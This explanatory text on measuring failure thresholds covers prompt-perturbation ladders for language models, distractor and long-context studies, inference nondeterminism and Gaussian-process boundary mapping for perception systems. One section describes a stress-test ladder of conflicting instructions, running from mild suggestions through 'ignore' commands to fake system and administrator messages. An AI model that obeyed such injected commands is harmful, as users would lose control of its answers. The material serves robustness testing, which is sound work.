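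When Fornasiere and colleagues asked eight models which kind of disturbance had been applied, dropout or Gaussian noise, more noise often made the answers worse. Accuracy rose steadily with both kinds in only two models, Qwen3-32B and Qwen3.8-27B. Qwen3-32B strongly preferred to answer "dropout", so from the lowest levels to the highest, its accuracy rose from 95.8 to 99.0 per cent for dropout but only from 4.4 to 14.5 per cent for Gaussian noise. A search for the level at which it names Gaussian noise correctly half the time would find no bracket, because accuracy rises steadily but stays far below 50 per cent. When the researchers renamed the choices "masking" and "jitter", the preference almost disappeared, and the model identified the noise correctly up to 86.7 per cent of the time.

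## Prompt changes of increasing severity: no natural scale and no fixed answer

A steering strength is a number, so a tester can always try the midpoint between two settings. Prompts have no natural scale of severity, so to find how much rewording, clutter or pressure makes a language model fail, the tester has to write a series of prompts, called a *severity ladder* here, and judge how to order them from least to most severe.

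Bisection can work without a unit because it needs only the order of the levels, just as a search through a program's history needs only the order of the versions. Without a unit, the result is no more precise than "between level 3 and level 4", and it means little to anyone who doesn't have the same set of levels. Putting the levels in the wrong order is a worse problem, because the response curve may then rise and fall even if the model's response changes in only one direction as prompts get harder.

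### Building a ladder out of text

Golsefid (2026), in *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations*, built seven families of prompt changes, each with five levels of increasing severity, and applied them to 100 grade-school mathematics problems with a single numerical answer each. Six families leave that answer unchanged. The seventh makes the question unanswerable, so the model should point this out instead of giving a number.

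The table gives each model's *collapse point*, the first level at which its accuracy fell below 80 per cent of its accuracy on the unchanged problems. A dash means that the model's accuracy never fell that far.

| Family | What rises with the level | o4-mini | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-4o mini | phi4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | distance from the original wording | – | – | – | – |
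| Typing errors | density of errors | – | – | – | 2 |
| Formatting | disruption of the layout | – | – | – | – |
| Irrelevant facts | amount of distracting content | – | – | 1 | – |
| Added context | amount of padding | – | – | 3 | – |
| Conflicting instructions | forcefulness of the conflict | 5 | 5 | 2 | 4 |
| Unanswerable questions | nothing (five different kinds) | 3 | 3 | 3 | 5 |

A language model wrote the candidate prompts, and each had to pass several checks. A program confirmed that each prompt still contained the problem's numbers. For four of the families, a language model checked that the new text still implied the original, and a judge model checked, for example, that added facts were irrelevant. Of 5,673 candidates, 4,473 passed. Golsefid then assigned each prompt to its measured level, so a prompt requested at level 3 but measured at level 2 counted as level 2.

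Without such checks, a correct answer might be counted as a failure because the rewording changed the question. But the checks can also distort the curve. If they reject severe prompts more often than mild ones, the prompts left at the highest severity level may be unusually clear.

Five of the ladders measure severity by how much of the text changed. The similarity of two texts is twice the number of matching characters divided by their combined length, and severity is 1 minus that. If a tester adds 200 characters to a 200-character problem, the similarity is 400/600 and the severity is 0.33. The meaning of the added text doesn't affect the score, so a remark about the weather gets the same severity as a misleading price of the same length. Each family also has its own cut-offs, so level 3 for formatting is not comparable with level 3 for paraphrase.

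Of the seven ladders, the one for conflicting instructions is the closest to a user disagreeing with the model. The most forceful phrase in the added text determines the level. Level 1 covers mild suggestions such as "perhaps", level 2 covers hints at a wrong operation, and level 3 covers words such as "ignore". Level 4 covers commands that pose as system messages, and level 5 covers commands that claim an administrator's authority. People would probably rank them in the same order, but a model trained to resist fake system messages might fail less often at level 4 than at level 2.

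Counting changes makes a ladder more exact, but not necessarily better ordered. In *TESTNAV*, Arif, Hartung and colleagues (2026) define the levels of some text ladders as one to five edits. Another ladder switches the case of letters with probabilities of 10, 20, 35, 50 and 70 per cent, so its steps are uneven. The researchers also warn that a text's resemblance to the original does not fall steadily as the number of perturbations grows.

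### What a collapse point leaves out

The collapse point comes from scanning upwards, which is sensible on such a short ladder. Once the tester knows that the model passes the unchanged problems and fails at level 5, bisection has to test up to three more levels, or four in all. That saves one level out of five, but could miss a reversal at the levels it skips.

A collapse point records only the first failing level. GPT-4o mini collapsed at level 2 under conflicting instructions, and its collapse point would be the same whether it recovered at level 3 or kept failing. Readers need the accuracy at every level, as well as the collapse point, to tell a threshold from a failure band.

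The 80 per cent rule also sets a different pass mark for each model. Golsefid's strongest model, o4-mini, solved 98 per cent of the unchanged problems, so its pass mark is 78 per cent. phi4-mini solved 72 per cent, so its pass mark is 58 per cent. If, at a given level, both models recognised 70 per cent of the unanswerable questions, only o4-mini would have collapsed.

The levels for unanswerable questions are five kinds of question, and they are not meant to be degrees of severity. The models recognised missing information 92 to 95 per cent of the time, fabricated evidence 78 to 90 per cent, values nobody can know yet 36 to 74 per cent, and invented entities 33 to 67 per cent. For impossible premises, the rate was 47 per cent for phi4-mini and 7 or 8 per cent for the others. A tester who put the kinds in another order would get a different threshold from the same answers.

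Combining the families also makes it hard to tell which of them caused a drop in accuracy. Across all families, o4-mini's accuracy fell to 65 per cent at level 5, a sharp drop that Golsefid attributes to impossible premises. If o4-mini had kept its original accuracy on everything else, questions with impossible premises would have to make up over a third of level 5 to explain the drop, but unanswerable questions of all kinds make up only 9 per cent of the whole suite. Either level 5 has an unusual mix of tests, or other families contribute much of the drop, as conflicting instructions certainly do.

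Some changes may improve accuracy. Golsefid also calculates *Stability*, an accuracy score that gives more weight to heavily changed prompts. In eight of the 24 combinations of a model and an answer-preserving family, Stability was higher than accuracy on the unchanged problems. Seven of these gains were one percentage point or less. The largest was for phi4-mini with added context, where Stability was 77.6 per cent and accuracy on the unchanged problems was 72.3 per cent. Extra context might help a small model, but the gain could also come from chance, the weighting, or a different mix of problems after the checks.

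### Distractors and context length

Some kinds of severity can be expressed as a number, such as the count of misleading sentences in a prompt or the prompt's length in tokens. The order of the prompts is then unambiguous, but the system's response may still not be monotone.

In *Context Poisoning as Extreme-Value Attention Interference in Long-Context Language Models* (2026), Ghaffari, Fatehi and colleagues hid a code among 50 distracting sentences and asked a small open model to find it. They varied how many of the 50 were decoys, which repeated the true sentence with a different number. Each result comes from 15 trials. The last row shows the accuracy of guessing among the true code and the decoys.

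| Decoys | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 35 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's accuracy (%) | 100 | 67 | 33 | 40 | 7 | 13 | 7 | 7 | 0 |
| Guessing (%) | 100 | 50 | 33 | 25 | 17 | 9 | 5 | 3 | 2 |

Accuracy rises twice, from two decoys to three and from five to ten. Ghaffari and colleagues point out that each rise comes from one extra correct answer. Even if the true rates were those in the last row, about a quarter of such experiments would show a rise from two decoys to three.

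The match with guessing suggests that the question has become unanswerable. If the decoys differ from the true sentence only in the number, nothing in their wording shows which code is right. The ladder may then measure how quickly the question becomes unanswerable, rather than how easily the model gets distracted.

Length alone did much less harm. In another of their experiments, GPT-4.1 answered the same 100 questions with increasing amounts of surrounding text.

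| Context length (thousands of tokens) | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 128 | 256 | 512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (%) | 66 | 65 | 68 | 65 | 59 | 59 | 57 |

The rise in accuracy between 8,000 and 16,000 tokens represents three more correct answers. If the pass mark is 80 per cent of the starting accuracy, or about 53 per cent, the model passes at every length tested, so bisection has no failing point with which to bracket a threshold.

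Replacing harmless text with misleading text has a stronger effect. In *The First Drop of Ink*, Gao, Chen and Huang (2026) kept the length fixed and varied the share of "hard" distractors, passages on the right topic that don't contain the answer. In one set of results at 128,000 tokens, accuracy fell from 87 to 72.5 per cent as the share rose from zero to 10 per cent, then only to 62 per cent as the share rose to 100. A threshold in the steep part of this curve is easy to locate, but between shares of 40 and 100 per cent accuracy drops by only four points and each result has a standard error of about 3.4 points, so a search could stop almost anywhere in that range.

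Their explanation rests on *attention*, the mechanism by which a model weighs the parts of its input. They found by measurement that a token in a hard distractor competes with the right passage about 340 times as strongly as a token of simple filler. At a 10 per cent share, hard distractors already account for about 97 per cent of the competition, so adding more changes little. They also prove that, if these strengths are fixed, attention to the right passage falls monotonically as their share rises, though accuracy need not follow attention exactly.

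In the same model's results at 128,000 tokens, all eight curves go up somewhere, and accuracy rises at 19 of the 88 steps between neighbouring shares. Most of these rises are small enough to be chance. The most awkward curve for a threshold search comes from HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts, with random Wikipedia passages as the filler:

| Share of hard distractors (%) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 40 | 60 | 80 | 90 | 100 |
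|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (%) | 49 | 51 | 49 | 44.5 | 45 | 43.5 | 38 | 41.5 | 45 | 41.5 | 44 | 48 |

Under Golsefid's rule, the pass mark would be 39.2 per cent and the collapse would be reported at a share of 20 per cent. Bisection would stop after testing the two ends, because both would pass. The ten-point recovery between shares of 20 and 100 per cent is about twice its standard error, but anyone who looks through dozens of curves should expect to find a few like it by chance.

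A severity scale based on similarity can fail more clearly. Ghaffari and colleagues gave models 300 records and varied how the wrong records resembled the right one. Claude Sonnet 4 answered every question correctly when the wrong records were unrelated or covered the same subject. Its accuracy fell to 88.9 per cent when they shared the right record's format, then returned to 100 per cent when they had similar names. The similar-name group scored 0.317 on the study's measure of name overlap, and the others scored 0.01 or less. If a tester used that measure as the stress level and set a pass mark of 95 per cent, the model would pass, fail, then pass again as stress increased. Ghaffari and colleagues warn against treating the four types as a single scale.

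Adding wrong options to a multiple-choice question gives a more orderly curve. *CLEAR* (2026), a study of medical questions, found that each additional wrong option lowered accuracy, even for GPT-5.2. If a model scored every option separately and chose the highest, a new wrong option could only lower its accuracy, because it can outscore the right answer but can't remove an option that already does. Real models read the options together, so this argument is only a guide. Part of the decline comes from guessing, which succeeds half the time with two options and a quarter of the time with four.

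### Why temperature zero is not enough

A language model normally chooses each token at random, using probabilities it calculates. The *temperature* setting controls how much this choice can vary. Pinhanez, Cavalin and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs*, asked models each multiple-choice question ten times at each of three temperatures. They counted a model as consistent on a question if it gave the same answer at least nine times.

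The share of questions that Llama-3-8B-instruct answered consistently fell from 79 per cent at a temperature of 0.3 to 50 per cent at 1.0. Its average accuracy fell only from 64.5 to 61.6 per cent, and varied by less than half a percentage point between repeats at the same temperature. A threshold for average accuracy over many questions can therefore be stable even when the threshold for a single question is not. Larger models were more consistent, with Llama-3.3-70B answering at least 94 per cent of questions consistently at every temperature.

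At a temperature of zero, a model always picks the most probable token, so its output should be deterministic. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) reports that a large Qwen model gave 80 different answers when sent the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

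The variation arises as follows.

1. A server processes several users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch depends on how busy it is.
2. The programs that add up long lists of numbers divide the work differently for different batch sizes.
3. Adding the same numbers in a different order changes the rounding, and so slightly changes the tokens' scores.
4. If two tokens are almost tied, the change can put the other one first.
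5. Every later token depends on that choice, so the answers drift apart.

In CARLA, the order of events can depend on which thread runs first. Here, the server gives identical results whenever it receives an identical set of requests. But users don't control each other's requests, so the results look random to each of them. When Thinking Machines used *batch-invariant* programs, which add numbers in the same order at every batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical. In a speed test with a smaller model, these programs raised the time for 1,000 requests from 26 to 42 seconds.

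Two outputs can differ in wording and still get the same verdict. Both versions of Feynman's birthplace, for example, would pass a test of that fact. The verdict is more likely to change when a model works through a long chain of reasoning, because an early difference can change the final answer.

Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, measured this at temperature zero under 12 combinations of graphics card, number of cards and batch size. On 30 competition problems, one small reasoning model's accuracy had a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points, or nearly three problems, when it ran in BF16, a common 16-bit number format, and zero when it ran in the more precise 32-bit format, FP32. On a set of 500 problems, over 90 per cent of the model's answers diverged at some point in BF16, compared with 2.2 per cent in FP32. But its accuracy on that set had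 a standard deviation of only about 1 point in BF16, because individual changes largely cancelled out.

FP32 roughly doubles the memory and time a model needs, but Yuan and colleagues recommend it for anyone who reports a single run at temperature zero. Otherwise, they advise random sampling with several runs and reporting the average with error bars.

*Beyond Reproducibility* (Fu, Martínez and colleagues, 2026) examined token probabilities over 50 runs of each prompt. Numerical variation had the largest effect on probabilities between 0.2 and 0.8 and a negligible effect near 0 and 1. (The abstract gives a wider range, 0.1 to 0.9.) With only two candidate tokens, the first token's probability is a logistic function of the difference between their scores. If rounding raises that difference by 0.1, a probability of 0.5 becomes 0.525, but a probability of 0.99 becomes only 0.991.

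This is a problem for a threshold search, because the right answer and a wrong one may be almost equally likely near the failure threshold, where bisection does most of its tests. Fu and colleagues suggest that a tester can estimate this sensitivity from the token probabilities of one run. Short answers also help, because they contain fewer tokens at which the output could change.

A tester can't simply choose a safe batch size. Fu and colleagues, who varied the other prompts in the batch, found more variation in larger batches. Yuan and colleagues, who varied the number of graphics cards, found more in smaller ones.

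### Errors that repeating a run cannot fix

Repeated runs reduce noise from sampling and numerical differences, but not a grader's systematic errors. Gao and colleagues first marked answers by searching them for the exact text of the reference answer. On HotpotQA, this wrongly failed 36 of 200 answers, for example because the model wrote "3" instead of "three". Wrongly failing 18 answers in every 100 lowers a true accuracy of 68 per cent to a measured 50 per cent. They switched to a language model as judge, and a manual check found that it had wrongly failed 17 of 400 answers.

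The kind of error may also change with the stress level. Ghaffari and colleagues noticed that with more decoys, the model sometimes listed several codes. Their grader checked whether the answer contained the true code, so it could pass such a list. A grader like this passes more wrong answers as the prompts become more severe, which can make a threshold look higher than it is.

A hosted model may change during the search. Fu and colleagues cite research on detecting providers that quietly substitute a cheaper or less precise version. If a tester runs level 1 on Monday and level 5 on Friday, a change in the model on Wednesday looks like an effect of severity. Running the levels in random order prevents this, and rerunning the unchanged prompts at the end can reveal a change in the model. Requesting a dated version of the model, as Ghaffari and colleagues did with GPT-4.1, also helps.

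Finally, each level of severity contains many possible prompts. With 20 documents in the prompt, Ghaffari and colleagues found that a small model answered 52.5 per cent of questions correctly when the relevant document came first, but only 32.5 to 40 per cent when it came later. When that document stayed first, accuracy was 55, 52.5 and 55 per cent with 10, 20 and 30 documents. The arrangement of documents within a level therefore affected accuracy more than the level itself, which was the number of documents. Formatting can have an even larger effect. Golsefid cites a study in which it changed accuracy on one task by up to 76 points.

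### Repeats and rewordings

A perfectly repeatable model always passes or always fails a given prompt, but it can still fail at level 2 of the ladder and pass at level 3. Batch-invariant programs remove the noise between runs, but they can't put the prompts in the right order or prevent such reversals.

Repeating one prompt also doesn't show how the model handles other prompts at the same level. Suppose a model fails on one polite suggestion to subtract instead of add, and fails again on 99 repeats. The tester knows that this suggestion makes the model fail, but not whether 10% or 90% of similar suggestions would.

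The tester must therefore specify how to generate prompts at each level, as well as the model version, its settings and the grader, for the threshold to be well defined. The response curve gives the probability, at each level, that a randomly generated prompt fails on a single run. This curve has a single threshold only if it crosses the chosen failure rate once. If another tester writes the prompts differently, the threshold may change even though the model hasn't.

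A tester who needs a monotone answer can ask whether *any* prompt at or below a given severity level makes the model fail. As with nested sets of perturbations, a failure found at level 2 also counts as a failure at every higher level. But there are too many prompts to check them all, so passing means only that the tester has found no failure yet.

### Dividing a budget of 100 runs

Suppose a tester can afford 100 runs and has to divide them among levels, wordings and repeats. With W wordings at a level and R runs of each, the estimated failure rate has a variance of

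s²/W + v/(WR),

where s is the standard deviation of the failure probability between wordings, and v is the average variance of a single run of one wording. More repeats reduce only the second term, while more wordings reduce both.

In this example, half the possible wordings at each level fail on 20 per cent of runs and the other half on 80 per cent. The overall failure rate is 50 per cent, s is 0.3 and v is 0.16. The table gives standard errors in percentage points.

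| Levels | Wordings per level | Repeats per wording | Error from wordings | Error from repeats | Combined error per level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 100 | 30 | 4 | 30.3 |
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 9.5 | 4 | 10.3 |
| 1 | 100 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| 5 | 1 | 20 | 30 | 8.9 | 31.3 |
| 5 | 4 | 5 | 15 | 8.9 | 17.5 |
| 5 | 20 | 1 | 6.7 | 8.9 | 11.2 |
| 10 | 10 | 1 | 9.5 | 12.6 | 15.8 |

The estimate in the first row is within a few points of the failure rate for that wording, but 30 points away from the rate for the level. The repeats alone don't show the larger error. For any fixed number of runs per level, using a different wording for each run gives the most accurate average.

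Making the model deterministic doesn't make that average more precise. If half the wordings always fail and half never do, 100 wordings still give a standard error of 5 percentage points. Determinism does make repeats unnecessary, so those runs can test more wordings instead.

As with METR's tasks, repeating the same wording helps to show whether the model fails half the time on every wording or every time on half of them. The difference matters to a developer who wants to fix the failures. Repeats are also easier to produce than new wordings, which have to be written and checked. About a fifth of Golsefid's candidate wordings failed the checks.

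More levels locate the threshold more precisely but leave fewer runs for each. A compromise is to start with eight wordings at each of five levels, which takes 40 runs, and then spend the other 60 on the two levels on either side of the apparent crossing. Those two levels get 38 wordings each and a standard error of about 8 points, compared with 11 for an even split. This plan assumes the first stage found the right part of the ladder, and it gives the other three levels too few runs to reveal a modest reversal.

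Detecting reversals takes far more runs. With 20 wordings at each of five levels, the difference between two levels has a standard error of about 16 points, so even a 20-point recovery could easily be chance. To detect a 10-point recovery at two standard errors, the tester needs about 200 wordings at each of the two levels. Using the same questions at every level reduces that number, because differences in their difficulty then largely cancel out.

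## Perception systems with several parameters: mapping the boundary as a surface

A single failure threshold is rarely enough to describe a *perception system*, the part of a machine that turns camera images or other sensor readings into an estimate of its surroundings. A camera system for detecting other aircraft can fail because it covers too little of the sky, detects aircraft too late, or sometimes misses them at close range. The machine's tolerance for one of these weaknesses depends on how severe the others are. The passing combinations therefore form a region, and the tester has to find its failure boundary, which is a curve when two parameters vary and a surface when three do.

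Testing one parameter at a time doesn't reveal the boundary's shape. Suppose a system tolerates either of two sensor errors up to size 1 when the other is absent. It might fail when the sum of the errors reaches 1, when the sum of their squares reaches 1, or only when one of them reaches 1. The individual thresholds are the same in all three cases, but the area of the safe region is 0.5, 0.79 or 1. Mukai, Kato and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Balance Break?*, show a curved boundary in a simple duelling game. They varied a character's attack power and speed to find combinations that kept its win rate between 40 and 60 per cent. Because the two parameters interact, a search along one axis can miss parts of the boundary.

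### Walking along a monotone boundary

The easiest case is a system that is deterministic and monotone in both parameters, so that raising either one never turns a failure into a pass. Suppose each parameter has 20 levels, which makes a grid of 400 combinations. Columns stand for levels of the first parameter and rows for levels of the second. The tester can follow the boundary across the grid:

1. Start with the first parameter at its lowest level and the second at its highest.
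2. If the test fails, everything further along that row fails too, so move down to the next row.
3. If the test passes, everything below it in that column passes too, so move across to the next column.
4. Stop on leaving the grid.

Each test settles the rest of a row or a column. The walk ends after 20 failures or 20 passes, so it takes at most 39 tests. Bisecting each row separately takes up to five tests per row, or 100 in all. The walk is close to the best possible. A monotone boundary can cross this grid in about 137.8 billion ways, slightly more than 2³⁷, so no method can guarantee finding the boundary in fewer than 38 pass/fail tests.

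Bisection needs fewer tests than the walk on a long, thin grid. With 20 levels of one parameter and 1,000 of the other, the walk may need 1,019 tests, while bisecting along the 1,000 levels needs at most 200. An occasional wrong result does less harm in the walk, where it misplaces the boundary in only one row or column.

With three parameters of 20 levels each, the tester can map the boundary one slice at a time in at most 780 tests, instead of testing all 8,000 combinations. Each additional parameter multiplies that maximum by 20, so six parameters could take 6.24 million tests. Monotonicity also has to hold for every parameter, and a single failure band like the one in the crossing example breaks it.

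### Estimating the whole surface from a few tests

*Level set estimation* uses the tests done so far to estimate the failure probability at every combination of parameter values, then tests where it is least clear whether that probability is above or below the target. It does not require monotonicity. The usual tool is a *Gaussian process*, a statistical model that gives a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for the unknown value at every combination.

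The model assumes that nearby points have similar values. A function called the *kernel* states how similar, and a common choice gives two points at distance d a correlation of

k(d) = e^(−d²/(2ℓ²)),

where ℓ is the *length scale*. The correlation is 0.61 at a distance of one length scale, 0.14 at two and 0.01 at three. A test therefore reveals a lot about its close neighbours and almost nothing about points three length scales away, where σ stays near its starting value.

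The standard rule for classifying points compares an interval around the mean with the target θ. Ishibashi, Matsui and colleagues (2025), in *An (ε,δ)-accurate level set estimation with a stopping criterion*, write it as follows:

- If μ − βσ > θ, the point is above the target.
- If μ + βσ < θ, the point is below the target.
- Otherwise, the point is still ambiguous.

With β = 1.96, the interval covers 95 per cent of the model's probability for that point. To choose the next test, Bryan and colleagues proposed the *straddle score* in 2005:

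1.96σ − |μ − θ|.

The score is positive exactly when the interval contains the target, such as a failure probability of 10 per cent. The tester runs the candidate point with the highest score.

| Candidate | Mean (%) | Standard deviation (points) | Interval (%) | Classification | Straddle score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12 | 2 | 8.1 to 15.9 | ambiguous | 1.9 |
| B | 25 | 10 | 5.4 to 44.6 | ambiguous | 4.6 |
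| C | 4 | 2 | 0.1 to 7.9 | below target | −2.1 |

The tester runs B next, although A's mean is much closer to the target. B is probably above 10 per cent, but the model's estimate for it is so uncertain that a few runs may show whether it is. If those runs give B a mean of 24 per cent and a standard deviation of 4 points, its interval is 16.2 to 31.8 per cent, which puts B above the target and makes A the best candidate.

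The choice of score may not matter much. On three standard test functions, Ishibashi and colleagues found that no scoring rule clearly beat the simplest one, which is to test wherever σ is largest.

### From passes and failures to a smooth surface

Ordinary Gaussian process regression is designed for numerical measurements with normally distributed errors, and a pass/fail test provides neither. One remedy is to test each combination of parameter values many times and use the share of failures as the measurement. At a true failure probability of 10 per cent, 100 runs give a standard error of 3 percentage points and 5,000 runs give 0.4.

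Another is to work with log-odds, as Moss, Kochenderfer and colleagues (2023) do in *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems*. The log-odds of 0 and 1 are infinite, so they first replace these results with values slightly above 0 and slightly below 1. If a pass counts as 0.01 and a failure as 0.99, for example, the log-odds are −4.6 and 4.6. The Gaussian process fits a surface through these values, and a logistic curve turns each prediction back into a number between 0 and 1. The predicted boundary lies where the surface crosses zero, which corresponds to 50 per cent.

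A *classification* Gaussian process avoids the made-up values. It assumes that a hidden smooth surface sets the probability of each result, and finds the surfaces that best fit the passes and failures. Lyu, Binois and Ludkovski (2020), in *Evaluating Gaussian Process Metamodels and Sequential Designs for Noisy Level Set Estimation*, propose this for simulators with occasional extreme outputs, because only the sign of each output then affects the model. They also use a version that forces the surface to be monotone in chosen parameters. For example, a tester who can prove monotonicity for speed but not for camera angle can impose it on speed alone.

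### What can hide between the tests

Assuming smoothness lets the tester draw conclusions about untested points, as assuming monotonicity does in bisection. There may be several failure regions, and they may lie anywhere, but the model can misclassify a region as safe if it is much smaller than the assumed length scale.

The length scale can affect whether the search finds the earlier failure band from 0.30 to 0.35. Suppose a tester has run noise-free tests at 0.2 and 0.4, and both passed. With a length scale of 0.2, the standard deviation at 0.32 falls to 17 per cent of its starting value, so the search is likely to go elsewhere. With a length scale of 0.05, the standard deviation there is still 96 per cent of its starting value, so the search will probably return and find the band.

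The short length scale is safer but, like a finer grid, needs many more tests. Estimating the length scale from the results doesn't remove the problem. If every test so far has passed, a long length scale fits the results very well, and the model then gives low uncertainty even where there is little test evidence.

### Requirements for a perception system

Designers can use level set estimation to work out how good a perception system needs to be before they build it. In *Efficient Determination of Safety Requirements for Perception Systems*, Katz, Corso and colleagues (2023) simulated the whole machine with a perception system of adjustable quality and looked for the combinations of quality parameters that kept the machine's failure probability below a limit. They counted a combination as safe only if their model gave it at least a 95 per cent probability of meeting the limit.

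Their first example is a pendulum that a controller has to keep upright. A camera estimates its angle and its speed of rotation, and the two parameters are the typical sizes of the errors in these estimates. An episode fails if the pendulum leans more than 45 degrees, and the highest acceptable failure probability is 10 per cent. To obtain the true answer for comparison, they simulated 10,000 episodes at each point of a 21 by 21 grid, or 4.41 million in all.

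A Gaussian process found most of the safe set after 5,000 episodes, about 0.1 per cent of that total. It chose its tests by how much each was expected to enlarge the safe set.

Katz and colleagues also tried *threshold bandits*, which choose a combination before each episode and so avoid spending a fixed number of runs on obviously unsafe ones. The method uses each combination's passes and failures to calculate the probability that its failure rate is below the limit. It favours combinations that look safe or have had few runs, and stops testing a combination once it enters the safe set. It also found most of the safe set in 5,000 episodes, but wrongly included one unsafe combination.

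Threshold bandits treat neighbouring combinations as unrelated, which wastes episodes. If every failure rate is equally likely at the start, a combination needs at least 28 passes before the probability of meeting the 10 per cent limit exceeds 95 per cent, so 500 episodes could clear at most 17 of the 441 combinations.

The new method, *smoothing bandits*, adds weighted counts of passes and failures from neighbouring combinations to each combination's own. Ten passes or ten failures at a distance of one length scale count as about six. The method needed 500 episodes to find most of the safe set. After 2,000 episodes, the set it identified as safe included two unsafe combinations.

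Sharing results between neighbouring combinations is risky where the failure probability changes quickly, because passes on the safe side of the boundary then count as evidence that combinations on the unsafe side are safe. Katz and colleagues therefore estimate a separate length scale for each combination by checking how well its neighbours' results, shared over various distances, would have predicted its own. The estimated length scales were short where the failure probability changed quickly and long where it changed steadily.

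The second example is a small aircraft that uses a camera to avoid other aircraft. The camera has three parameters: the distance at which it stops detecting aircraft (1,000 to 3,000 metres), a number that sets how reliably it detects them within that distance, and its horizontal field of view (30 to 100 degrees). A failure is a near mid-air collision, and the limit is 30 per cent of simulated encounters. The full grid had 3,528 parameter combinations and took 35.28 million simulated encounters.

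These parameters simplify a real detector, whose performance doesn't fall along a straight line as distance grows. The researchers drew each line below the measured performance of a real network, so the simplified camera should perform worse than the network. In a check on 200 encounters, it led to more near collisions. A requirement based on it should therefore err on the safe side.

In both examples, smoothing bandits with estimated length scales needed the fewest episodes, and more than 95 per cent of the combinations they declared safe were safe. With 100 episodes per test, the Gaussian process left out much of the safe set near the boundary. A combination judged only on its own 100 episodes has to fail on about 6 per cent of them or fewer to show that it meets a 10 per cent limit. With 5,000 episodes, 9.3 per cent is low enough, but using that many per test made the search far slower.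 The comparison favoured the Gaussian process in one way, because Katz and colleagues chose its length scale by trying many values, which would be impractical with a slow simulator.

### A runway detector, and the probability that it fails

A map of the boundary doesn't show how often a system will fail in use, because some failing conditions are common and others almost never occur. Moss and colleagues estimated the probability of failure with a method they call Bayesian Safety Validation. They applied it to a neural network that finds the runway in pictures from an aircraft's front camera. They reported that the work was supplementing the US aviation regulator's certification process for an autonomous cargo aircraft.

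The experiment varied two parameters in a flight simulator: the approach angle (1 to 7 degrees) and the distance to the runway (0.1 to 4 nautical miles). A test fails if the network does not detect the runway. An *operational model* gives the likelihood of each condition in service. In this model, the angle follows a bell curve centered on 3 degrees with a standard deviation of 0.5 degrees, and short distances are more likely than long ones.

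Each round of the search adds three tests:

1. *Exploration* tests where the Gaussian process is most uncertain.
2. *Boundary refinement* tests where the predicted failure value f is close to one half. It looks for high values of f(1 − f), which peaks at f = 0.5, and adds a small bonus for uncertainty.
3. *Failure sampling* draws a test from the predicted failure region, with likely conditions coming up more often.

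Early in the search, the operational model also steers exploration and boundary refinement towards likely conditions, but this influence gradually fades. At the end, the method places a 500 by 500 grid of points over the map, adds up the operational likelihood of the points predicted to fail, and divides that sum by the total likelihood of all the points.

After 333 rounds, or 999 runs, the search had found 571 failures in several separate regions. The estimated probability of a missed runway was 0.58 per cent, and the estimate had settled after just over 400 runs. Drawing 999 conditions at random from the operational model would have produced about six failures.

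Nobody knows the detector's true failure probability, so the evidence for accuracy comes from three artificial problems with known answers. Moss and colleagues fitted the same Gaussian process to 999 tests each time and changed only how they chose the tests. The table gives the error in the estimated failure probability as a percentage of the true value. Latin hypercube and Sobol sampling are two ways of spreading tests evenly.

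| How the tests were chosen | One large region, rare in service | Two separate squares | Three smooth regions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latin hypercube | 44.8 | 24.5 | 10.5 |
| Sobol sequence | 51.2 | 27.1 | 0.8 |
| Regular grid | 58.2 | 26.5 | 0.3 |
| Uniform random | 26.0 | 17.0 | 4.9 |
| Bayesian Safety Validation | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.1 |

On the first problem, even the worst of these methods classified over 99 per cent of the map correctly, but their estimates of the failure probability were wrong by a quarter or more. Service conditions in that problem are concentrated far from most of the failure region, so nearly all the failure probability comes from the part of the boundary nearest those conditions. A small error there affects the estimate more than large errors elsewhere. On the third problem, a plain grid did almost as well as the new method.

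Boundary refinement is the closest of the three rules to bisection, and like bisection it can keep refining the edge of one failure region while neglecting another. This happened in a test on the two squares with 90 runs, where boundary refinement alone gave an error of 94 per cent. Exploration alone gave 4.4 per cent, and all three rules together gave 3.6 per cent. Exploration provided most of the accuracy on this problem, while the other two rules mainly helped the search find more failures and likelier ones.

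The method can also handle systems that fail by chance. Moss and colleagues tested a simulated agent that has to locate itself from noisy observations and stop near a target. In one version, the agent failed on 0.041 per cent of ordinary runs and about 9 per cent of the runs chosen by the search. For such systems, they calculate the failure probability from the observed results rather than from the model's map, reweighting the results to correct for having tested some conditions more often than they occur.

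### Knowing when to stop

The obvious time to stop under the interval rule is when no ambiguous points are left, but a search may never get there. If a point's true value equals the target, its interval will still contain the target however narrow it becomes. In Ishibashi and colleagues' experiments on noisy 20 by 20 grids, searches set to continue until every point was classified usually used up their whole budget.

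Their solution is to accept a third answer, "close to the target", for points within a margin of ε/2 on either side. For each point, the Gaussian process gives the probability of being above the target, below it, or within the margin. The search assigns the point to whichever answer is most probable. The chance that this answer is wrong is then

r = min{P(above), P(below), P(not within the margin)}.

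The search next tests the point with the largest r. The chance that at least one point has the wrong answer can't exceed the sum of all the r values, so the search stops when that sum falls to 1 per cent.

Candidate A shows why the margin helps. The target is 10 per cent, with a margin of 1 point on either side. A's mean of 12 and standard deviation of 2 give it a 16 per cent chance of being below the target, so r is 0.16. If further tests bring the mean to 10.3 and the standard deviation to 0.3, that chance is still 16 per cent, but the chance of being outside the margin drops to about 1 per cent, so r falls to 0.01 and the search can move to other points.

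The rule stopped the search at about the point where accuracy levelled off. It did the same on maps of impurities in silicon for solar cells, where the grid had 161 by 121 points. Another rule, which stops when the estimated F-score reaches 0.95, sometimes stopped too early, because the user has to know in advance what score the problem allows.

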